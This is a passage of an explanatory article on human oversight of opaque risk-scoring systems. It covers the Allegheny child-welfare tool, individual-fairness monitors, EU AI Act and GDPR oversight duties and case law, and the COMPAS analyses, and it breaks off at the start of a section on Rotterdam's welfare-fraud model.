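# Human Oversight of Opaque Scoring Systems and the Monitoring of Individual Fairness

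## Risk scores, fairness scores and the people who oversee them

Public agencies, courts, banks and employers use software that turns a person's records into a *risk score*, a number that estimates how likely that person is to do or suffer something, such as defaulting on a loan, committing another crime or being neglected at home. A person often makes the final decision, and lawmakers rely on this *overseer* to catch cases where the score is wrong or unfair. But overseers can seldom see how the software calculated the score. Some researchers have therefore proposed a second program that checks whether the software treated similar people similarly and reports the result as a *fairness score*.

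When someone phones child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child seems neglected, a call screener enters the details and, with one click, generates a score between 1 and 20 from county records. Suppose the score is 17. A supervisor must then decide whether to send an investigator to the family or close the report.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's score ranks children by predicted risk. Each step on the scale covers five percent of the children in the reports that Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues studied (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019), so a score of 17 places a child above 80 percent of them and below the top 15 percent. When a report names several children, the supervisor sees the highest score among them. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, which describes the tool as still in use, presents the score as the likelihood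 that a child will experience harm within two years. The developers trained the 2019 version to predict a narrower outcome, the child's court-ordered removal from home within that time.

Under the county's rules of April 2019, a score above 17 on a report involving a child aged 16 or younger triggered an investigation by default. A supervisor could *override* the default, that is, depart from the score's recommendation, but had to justify this in writing. Our score of 17 is one point short of that *threshold*, so the supervisor gets no recommendation and has full discretion, as in 72 percent of reports. Overrides were common under the tool's first version. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that 61 percent of that version's "mandatory" scores led to an investigation.

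Workers have little time for each report, typically 30 to 60 minutes in Allegheny from start to finish. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar tool spent five to ten minutes on each case, including one or two minutes of discussion before the decision. Those teams worked without the score, but they also took five to ten minutes per case in a simulated session with it. A bare number is easy to misread at that speed. The Colorado tool studied in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) also displayed the estimated chance that a child would be removed from home, which was under 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a 15 and 48 percent for a 20. The workers seem to have discussed only the score. A 15 sounds close to the top of the scale, yet by the tool's estimate about six in seven children with that score will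 stay at home.

### Why the overseer cannot follow the number

A score is *opaque* when the person relying on it cannot inspect or follow how it was derived. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep the workings secret, or the person examining them may lack the technical training to understand them. The third source is machine learning itself, whose methods and scale can make it hard even for an expert with full access to explain why a particular case received its score.

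Allegheny County considerably reduced the secrecy around its tool by publishing the full list of predictors in its 2019 model, a regression that kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. The list is much more useful to a statistician than to a supervisor trained in social work, who cannot combine 126 weighted variables in the middle of a shift. Of the county's call screeners surveyed in 2017 about the tool's earlier version, 94 percent understood what the score predicted and 89 percent knew what the data sources contained, but nearly three-quarters occasionally met a score that seemed inaccurate and a further 11 percent met one frequently. They could tell a supervisor, go back over the data or contact technical staff. The Colorado workers whom Grimon and Mills studied also knew the inputs and the predicted event, and could look up nearly all the underlying information, but received no explanation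 of why a particular score was high or low. The developers there had also agreed with the county not to disclose which of the candidate variables the final model used.

Complexity would have been a bigger obstacle if Allegheny had chosen either of two other models that Vaithianathan and colleagues tested, one made of 500 decision trees and the other of 1,000. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Even if the county had published every branch, a trained reader would have had no practical way to trace one family's score through them by eye.

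Published code also doesn't show the records used to calculate a score. The county's software is meant to recognise when two entries belong to the same person, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged that it sometimes fails, and the score then omits whatever is under the second entry. Reading the published model would not reveal whether this had happened to the family with a score of 17. Publishing the model therefore addresses only secrecy, and only for people able to use what is published.

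What an outsider can learn depends heavily on the kind of access they have:

- With *logged decisions*, the record of past inputs and outputs, a person can compare people whom the system has already scored and calculate rates for whole groups.
- With *query access*, a person can submit chosen inputs, alter one detail at a time and see whether the output moves.
- With *internals*, meaning the code, model parameters, training data and design documents, a person can trace an output back through the calculation and look for the cause of a fault.

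Being able to query a system, rather than only read its logs, matters a great deal when checking whether one particular person got a fair result. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) point out that comparing real applicants depends on luck, because if nobody similar happened to apply, the logs contain no case that could reveal unfair treatment. Someone with query access can invent a similar applicant and compare the two results.

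Queries can also mislead when the tester's choices are predictable. The same researchers were led to work on fairness by the diesel emissions scandal, in which manufacturers fitted millions of cars with software that switched off exhaust cleaning outside the conditions of the official test. Regulators had a form of query access, since they could run a car and measure its emissions, but they always ran the same test.

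### Approving each decision, or watching and stepping in

"Human oversight" covers quite different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort them by what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision can be made without a human contribution, the human is *in the loop* and works as a gate. If the system produces decisions anyway, but the human can prevent or change them, the human is *on the loop* and works as a switch. A computer that acts only after someone approves therefore has a human in the loop, while one that gives someone thirty seconds to object and then acts has a human on the loop, even if the two screens look alike.

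When a report scores 17, the supervisor is in the loop, because the report has no outcome until the supervisor chooses one. The supervisor's role is less clear at a score of 20, because the report then goes to investigation by default and the supervisor has a special power to stop it. The supervisor is still in the loop if the investigation can't begin without a signature, but if it can, the supervisor's role is only to step in and stop it.

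A person can be on the loop without watching the system in real time. Allegheny's child-welfare managers review monthly quality reports on the tool. The reports come too late for the families they cover, but managers can use them to change how the tool treats later families. Officials who set and revise the threshold have influence even earlier, before any report arrives. Baum and Laux count both reviewing the reports and setting the threshold as corrective work.

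They reserve the word "overseer" for someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but is not an overseer. The definition is hard to meet in the many workplaces where one person both decides cases and oversees the system. A supervisor who decides every case with the help of the score is part of the process, and is badly placed to step back and ask whether the score itself has gone wrong. Baum and Laux suggest adding a separate reviewer who looks at patterns across many cases, or giving the front-line worker a tool that shows where their judgment departs from an independent benchmark, but they do not think either measure removes the conflict.

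*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough independent checking, is one reason for their caution. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for EU institutions, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced ones. The report also cites police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending and frequently followed its recommendation.

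The Durham case is weaker evidence of deference than the radiology experiment, because officers who checked each recommendation carefully and found most of them sound would also have followed most of them. In the radiology experiment, the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, so they could distinguish deference from agreement.

The EDPS notes that operators may also defer to a system because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves right. They may have checked the case and disagreed but gone along anyway, so training in critical thinking would do little for them. A manager who protected reasonable overrides might help a lot. The Colorado workers in Grimon and Mills's trial used the score without mechanically following it, which shows that deference is not inevitable.

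### Equal groups and unequal twins

An overseer who wants to check for unfairness has to know which kind to look for, because a system can satisfy one definition of fairness and fail another. *Group fairness* means that some rate, such as approvals or false alarms, is equal between groups. *Individual fairness* means that similar people receive similar outputs.

Suppose a bank has 200 loan applicants, 100 from each of two towns. It gives everyone a credit score and approves the 60 highest scorers in each town. The approval rate is 60 percent in both, so by this measure the groups fare equally. But applicants in the second town score higher, so the cut-off there is 655 points, compared with 640 in the first. Ana, from the first town, has 648 points and gets her loan. Ben, from the second, has the same income, debts and years in work as Ana and scores 649 points, but the bank turns him down.

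The bank could apply a single cut-off of 650 to everyone. It would then refuse both Ana and Ben, and the approval rates would diverge, to perhaps 52 percent in the first town and 64 percent in the second. Like any threshold, this one would still separate people with nearly equal scores, such as an applicant with 649 points and one with 650, just as Allegheny's rule separated a 17 from an 18. A check on individual fairness can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing the scores instead of the decisions.

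Individual fairness also needs a *similarity metric*, a rule for how similar two people are for a given decision. Ana and Ben count as near-identical only if the town is irrelevant. A bank that believed jobs in the second town were about to disappear would dispute that, and no calculation on the scores can settle the disagreement. The formal definitions take such a metric as given, so people have to choose it.

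Published statistics mostly concern groups. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of black children and 39 percent of white children received a score between 15 and 20. That difference is a reason to examine the tool more closely, but a supervisor can't tell from it whether a particular family's score of 17 would have been 12 if one minor detail in its records had been different.

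### A second number on the screen

Biewer and colleagues define a fairness score by comparing an actual person with a *counterpart*, who may be invented. Their *runtime monitor*, a program that runs while the scoring system is in use, searches for the counterpart whose treatment is hardest to reconcile with the person's own. It compares the gap between the system's outputs for the two people with the largest gap that the chosen rules allow for people so alike. A score between 0 and 1 means the gap is within the limit, and a negative score means it exceeds the limit.

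A risk score describes a person, while a fairness score describes how the system treated that person, so a high value of one does not imply a high or low value of the other. Biewer and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical university that uses software to score 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme. An employee called Unica rejects applicants below a threshold unless she finds something wrong with the scoring. The monitor gives three applicants a negative fairness score. One of them, Alexa, has a low score from the software and faces rejection. Her counterpart would pass, although he differs from her only in having a degree from the university one place below hers in the official ranking. Unica investigates and finds that Alexa's university, unlike the counterpart's, has mostly students of colour.

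John, who also has a negative fairness score, would have gone through to the next round. His counterpart scored far lower. Unica examines John's file, finds a test result of 13 percent and rejects him. In both cases the alarm flagged an inconsistency, and a person had to work out which of the two outcomes was wrong.

Unica is fictional, and she does her job very well. A real overseer would have to trust the monitor's similarity metric, limit and search, much as they already trust the risk score, and could be as prone to automation bias with the monitor as with the system it checks. Biewer and colleagues call the choice of suitable rules an open research problem. Their search also stops when time runs out, so a positive result means only that it found no violation by then. They warn that people may read this result as proof of fairness and come to trust the scoring system too much.

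Unlike a bare risk score, the monitor's fairness score comes with the counterpart used for the comparison, so an overseer can look at the two people side by side and judge whether the comparison makes sense. Biewer and colleagues had not yet run user studies to find out whether busy officials would make this check, or would treat a positive fairness score as clearance for the risk score beside it.

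## Legal requirements for human oversight

European Union law will soon require a human overseer for many scoring systems. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that generally count as high-risk, including recruitment, the credit scoring of individuals and decisions on public benefits. The Act divides the duties between a *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed, and a *deployer*, who uses it. When a bank buys a credit-scoring program from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

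Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. These measures matter most for the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

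### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. They don't have to be able to follow how it reached a particular score, so the article doesn't rule out opaque scores as such. For example, a supervisor might know that scores are unreliable for families who recently moved to the county without being able to reproduce any individual score. But the manual can only describe such weaknesses usefully if someone has tested the system and found them.

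Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since a bank could remind its staff of this bias every month and they might still accept every recommendation.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. A provider that displayed an estimated probability beside each score, as in Colorado, would have a good argument that it had enabled correct interpretation, even if nobody looked at the probability.

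The power to override is stronger because it covers individual cases. An overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output. But Article 14 does not stop an employer from requiring written reasons only when an overseer overrides the system, which makes it easier to agree with the output.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. A safe state is harder to picture for a child-protection score than for a factory machine, because reports of neglect keep arriving after someone switches off the software. It therefore has to include a way of handling those reports without the score.

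Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, but not for credit or welfare scoring. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These legal requirements are good evidence of what lawmakers demand, but they don't show that anyone can do it. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, so a provider could supply all five abilities to an overseer who never catches an error.

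### Duties of the organisation using the score

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

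Deployers remain free to organise their own resources, and Article 26 sets no minimum time per case. It is unclear whether one or two minutes of discussion about a family, as in Colorado, would count as adequate support for an overseer. A bank that complies with EU financial rules on internal governance automatically fulfils the duty to monitor.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Anyone who later checks the system's fairness will depend on these logs. Six months would be too short for a score like Allegheny's, which predicts what will happen within two years, because the deployer would delete the logs before it could find out whether the predictions had come true.

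### The 2026 amendments and the missing standards

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same date for these systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts or medical devices.

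Sources differ on when the EU adopted the change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The official text, which the Council published as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), records that Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

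Many existing scores will remain exempt for longer. If a system is already in use before the new duties start, the Act will apply to its operators only once its design changes significantly. A private bank could therefore keep using an old credit score indefinitely without meeting Article 14, provided it made no significant changes to the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

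One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official *harmonised standard* is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament briefing, they missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. Providers thus have no harmonised standard for testing whether a system is "effectively overseen", although Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

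The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have given Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The amendments also left Article 26's rules on staffing, monitoring and logs unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms. This could support a different criticism, that the Act demands too little of overseers.

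Two of the changes affect people who use or check scores. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 sets a stricter requirement for competence and training, which covers only the people assigned to oversight.

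The amended Act also makes it easier to look for discrimination. A bank that wants to know whether its score disadvantages an ethnic group may need data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provision does not require them to look for bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. The official text mentions risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as a case where bias could exclude groups from public services.

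### When producing a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

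Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for a human in the loop. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a structurally different role, an overseer on the loop. Requiring a clerk to sign every loan might take those loans outside Article 22 without providing any oversight in the sense of Article 14. A skilled overseer who monitors automatic refusals and reverses the bad ones might satisfy Article 14, but the refusals that nobody touches remain solely automated.

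Article 22 seems to give organisations a reason to add a person who just clicks "approve", a problem regulators saw early. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the EU's former data protection working party, which wanted oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". It also quotes 2020 guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, under which rubber-stamping a decision does not remove it from Article 22. The UK has since put a similar test into statute in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

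The EU Court of Justice addressed a related problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency that has since redesigned its score, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the result to lenders. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA for details. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

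The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

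After *SCHUFA*, whether a score falls under Article 22 depends on what the human at the end of the process does with it, not just on whether a human is present. This is a question of fact. A lender that can show its staff regularly depart from the score is in a much better position than one whose staff almost never do. But the Court set no minimum override rate, and a low rate alone doesn't show whether staff defer to the score or agree with it, as with the Durham police.

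### What a refused applicant can find out

When Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what this means in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check.

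The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to explain how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

This kind of explanation is similar to the comparison with a counterpart that a fairness score is based on. Suppose that Ben, whom the bank refused with 649 points, lived in the EU. An explanation that varied his town would show that he would have got the loan with Ana's address, but one that varied only his income would not. The Court did not say which details a company must vary, so a truthful explanation could still fail to reveal the unequal treatment.

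The credit agency in the Austrian case also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests in the particular case to decide how much the customer may see. National law may not provide that trade secrets always override the right of access. The ruling helps someone who can bring a complaint and wait for the outcome, but it doesn't give the bank employee using the score any more information.

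Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions in which a human plays a real part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere, and EU or national law can restrict it.

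A bank could describe the role of a score ("we refuse applicants below 655") without knowing how the provider's software produced it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. To do that, applicants would presumably need to know more than the cut-off.

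It is also unclear when Article 86 begins to apply, and the amendments to the Act's start dates do not resolve this. The postponement to December 2027 covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants concerns high-risk systems, and the main rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. Someone refused a loan today could argue that Article 86 already applies, and the bank could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk for this purpose.

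### What would make oversight effective

In its 2025 report, the EDPS also defined the adjectives legislators use to describe oversight, while stressing that it was not interpreting the law. Oversight is *meaningful* if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality. It is *effective* if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The definitions overlap, and both depend on results, so an employer would need more than a job description to show that it meets either one. It would have to compare decisions made with and without the overseer, and have some independent way of telling which were right.

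Human oversight requires, at a minimum, formal authority. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

In 2026 the EDPS turned its advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Much of it checks for arrangements such as training on automation bias, a maximum workload per shift, plain-language reasons for each output, and authority to halt the system without fear of reprisal. It also recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, which goes further than Article 14 does for credit or welfare scores.

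A few checklist items test what overseers do. Institutions should periodically have staff decide cases without the system. Where it is safe, they should also plant simulated errors and record how quickly and accurately staff respond. As in the radiology experiment, the tester knows the right answer. The checklist also lists override frequency as a possible performance measure. Frequent overrides could mean that the overseer is vigilant, but the EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in production at all. The EDPS does not offer the checklist as a formal test of legal compliance.

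A more basic account comes from Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They propose four conditions for an effective overseer:

- *Causal power*: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer can find out enough about the system and the situation to know when to act.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or pressure may prevent.
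- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer is trying to reduce the risks, and not, say, to clear the queue before lunch.

Most of Article 14 concerns causal power and epistemic access. Its clause on automation bias partly concerns self-control, but none of the five abilities it lists addresses what the overseer is trying to achieve. An opaque score mainly threatens epistemic access. A supervisor who has full power to override a score of 17 has little reason to do so if nothing in the file suggests it is wrong.

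*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It separates the *task layer*, where people may use an AI system to do a job, from the *oversight layer*, where other people monitor that work and step in. In the paper's hospital example, clinicians use a program that looks for bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for a gradual decline in the program's performance. In this framework, an Allegheny supervisor deciding how to respond to a report is working mainly in the task layer.

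The framework also divides oversight into *real-time* work on single outputs, *systemic* work that looks for patterns and leads to changes in the system or the organisation, and *compliance* work that enforces laws and contracts. Monitoring group fairness is systemic, since it needs data from many decisions. A monitor like that of Biewer and colleagues would count as real-time oversight, because it produces a result for one person while there is still time to act.

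Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they distinguish three levels of ambition. Overseers may take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, or they may detect and correct its errors. The most demanding level is *synergy*, in which the human and the system together do better than either would alone. This requires overseers to leave correct outputs alone as well as change wrong ones. The framework came out of discussions among specialists in fields from law to psychology. It helps assign jobs and spot gaps, but it is not a tested method, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet well understood.

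### Green's objection and the replies

Green thinks the whole approach rests on a mistake. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, including the Allegheny tool's documentation and *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed risk scores in sentencing so long as judges kept their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found the documents through searches, the academic literature and news stories, so the counts may not be typical of policy worldwide.

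He argues that all three approaches wrongly assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In the experiments he reviews, people were generally poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong, and they were often mistaken when they departed from its advice. A right to human review after the event is also weak because it relies on the person harmed to ask for help, and that person often lacks the money or knowledge to do so.

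Green draws a second, more damaging conclusion from this. An oversight rule that doesn't work is worse than no rule if everyone believes it works, because it removes a reason to scrutinize the system. An agency can then adopt a faulty system it would otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who failed to override it.

His alternative shifts the burden to the institution before it starts using the system. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. Human oversight would not justify using an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy. The agency would then have to publish its justification and obtain democratic approval before using the system. The AI Act requires providers to do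 some work in advance, but Article 14 does not require experimental evidence that overseers catch errors in practice.

The evidence is arguably more mixed than Green's conclusion implies. Green himself cites an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many erroneous scores. One favourable case doesn't show that oversight works in general, but it suggests that the setting matters and that a blanket claim that people can't oversee such tools goes too far.

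Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), accepts that overseers are unreliable and treats this as a problem of institutional design. Democracies already expect officials to fail and build in safeguards such as limited terms, collective decisions and duties to give reasons. Laux proposes applying similar principles to the people who oversee AI. Like Green, he wants institutions to compensate for the weakness of individuals. They differ mainly on whether to keep the individual overseer as a central safeguard while the evidence is poor.

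There are also reasons other than accuracy to give humans a role. A person who loses a benefit may reasonably want someone to hear their circumstances and answer for the result, even if that person makes at least as many mistakes as the software. Green grants that individual justice calls for human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. But these reasons support Article 22's right to be heard better than they support Article 14. The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks, and an overseer who listens patiently but never catches an error does not do that.

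## Case reports on scoring systems examined from outside

Much of what the public knows about faults in particular risk scores comes from journalists and researchers who had no part in building or using them. Their access varied widely. Those who examined an American reoffending score had only the scores and later outcomes, while two Dutch cities handed over their welfare-fraud models. A German credit agency now publishes the points that make up its main score.

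### COMPAS: results without the formula

American courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. According to ProPublica's 2016 article *Machine Bias*, Northpointe told reporters that its formula included factors such as education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

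ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a study of logged decisions. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They then searched public records for new offences within two years. They matched scores to records by name and date of birth, and in a sample of 400, just under 4 percent were paired with the wrong records.

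COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. For black and white defendants with two years of records, it counted:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

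Of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805, or 45 percent, as higher risk. For white defendants who did not reoffend, the figure was 349 out of 1,488, or 23 percent. Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48 percent of the white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 percent of the black defendants.

Northpointe rejected the analysis, arguing that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it, a property called *calibration*, and that COMPAS scores did. ProPublica's own counts largely support the claim that COMPAS was calibrated. Of the people rated higher risk, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

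Both sides can be right, because a score's flags can be correct equally often in two groups while its false alarm rates differ. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 500 in the first and 300 in the second will reoffend. A score flags 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second, and 70 percent of the flagged people in each group reoffend. That makes 350 correct flags in the first group and 210 in the second, so the score also catches 70 percent of the reoffenders in each. The other flags are false alarms, 150 in the first group and 90 in the second. They affect 30 percent of the 500 people in the first group who will not reoffend, but only about 13 percent of the 700 such people in the second.

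The general relationship is:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of the group that reoffends; v is the share of flagged people who reoffend; and c is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. If v and c are the same for two groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must also differ, unless the score produces no false alarms. In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The score also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders, 72 percent against 52 percent, which widened the gap in false alarm rates.

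The dispute is therefore about which kind of equality matters. A judge who sees a score of 8 wants to know how likely this person is to reoffend, and if the score is calibrated, the answer does not depend on race. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly rated high risk. The base rates are also questionable, because ProPublica could count only recorded offences. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a score can be calibrated to arrests without being calibrated to crime.

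ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied the two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This left too many reoffenders in the data and made the 63 and 59 percent figures too high. The false alarm rates are largely unaffected, because ProPublica calculated them only from people who did not reoffend.

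*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, used public data to infer parts of the formula. ProPublica had reported that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after adjusting for age, sex, previous crimes and later reoffending. Rudin's team argued that this adjustment got age wrong, which could look like an effect of race if black defendants are younger on average. Their reconstruction indicated that the score does not change with age in a straight line, contrary to what the developer had said. Once they subtracted their estimate of the age effect, the remainder did not necessarily depend on race.

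Their reconstruction is still a hypothesis about a secret formula, so it weakens ProPublica's claim about race without proving the opposite. It doesn't change the gap in false alarms, which comes from simple counts. The team's suspicion that COMPAS scores were often miscalculated is more worrying for anyone relying on a single score, and outsiders can't check the calculation without the formula.

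No judge could have seen the gap in false alarms while hearing cases, because it appears only when someone follows thousands of people for two years. Judges in Broward could also have misread women's scores. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

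In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence imposed after a hearing at which the judge referred to his COMPAS scores. He argued that he could not contest the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his own answers and the public records used as inputs, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required reports containing COMPAS scores to include written warnings. These had to mention that the formula is proprietary and that some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as higher risk.

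Checking the inputs would reveal a wrong date of birth, but not a badly chosen weight. The warnings also fall short, because they give a judge reason to doubt COMPAS in general but no way to tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

### Rotterdam: the model itself

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built by the consultancy Accenture, to estimate which welfare recipients were committing fraud. After long negotiations under freedom-of-information law with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, the city agreed to share the model. According to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), the city also sent the training data by accident.

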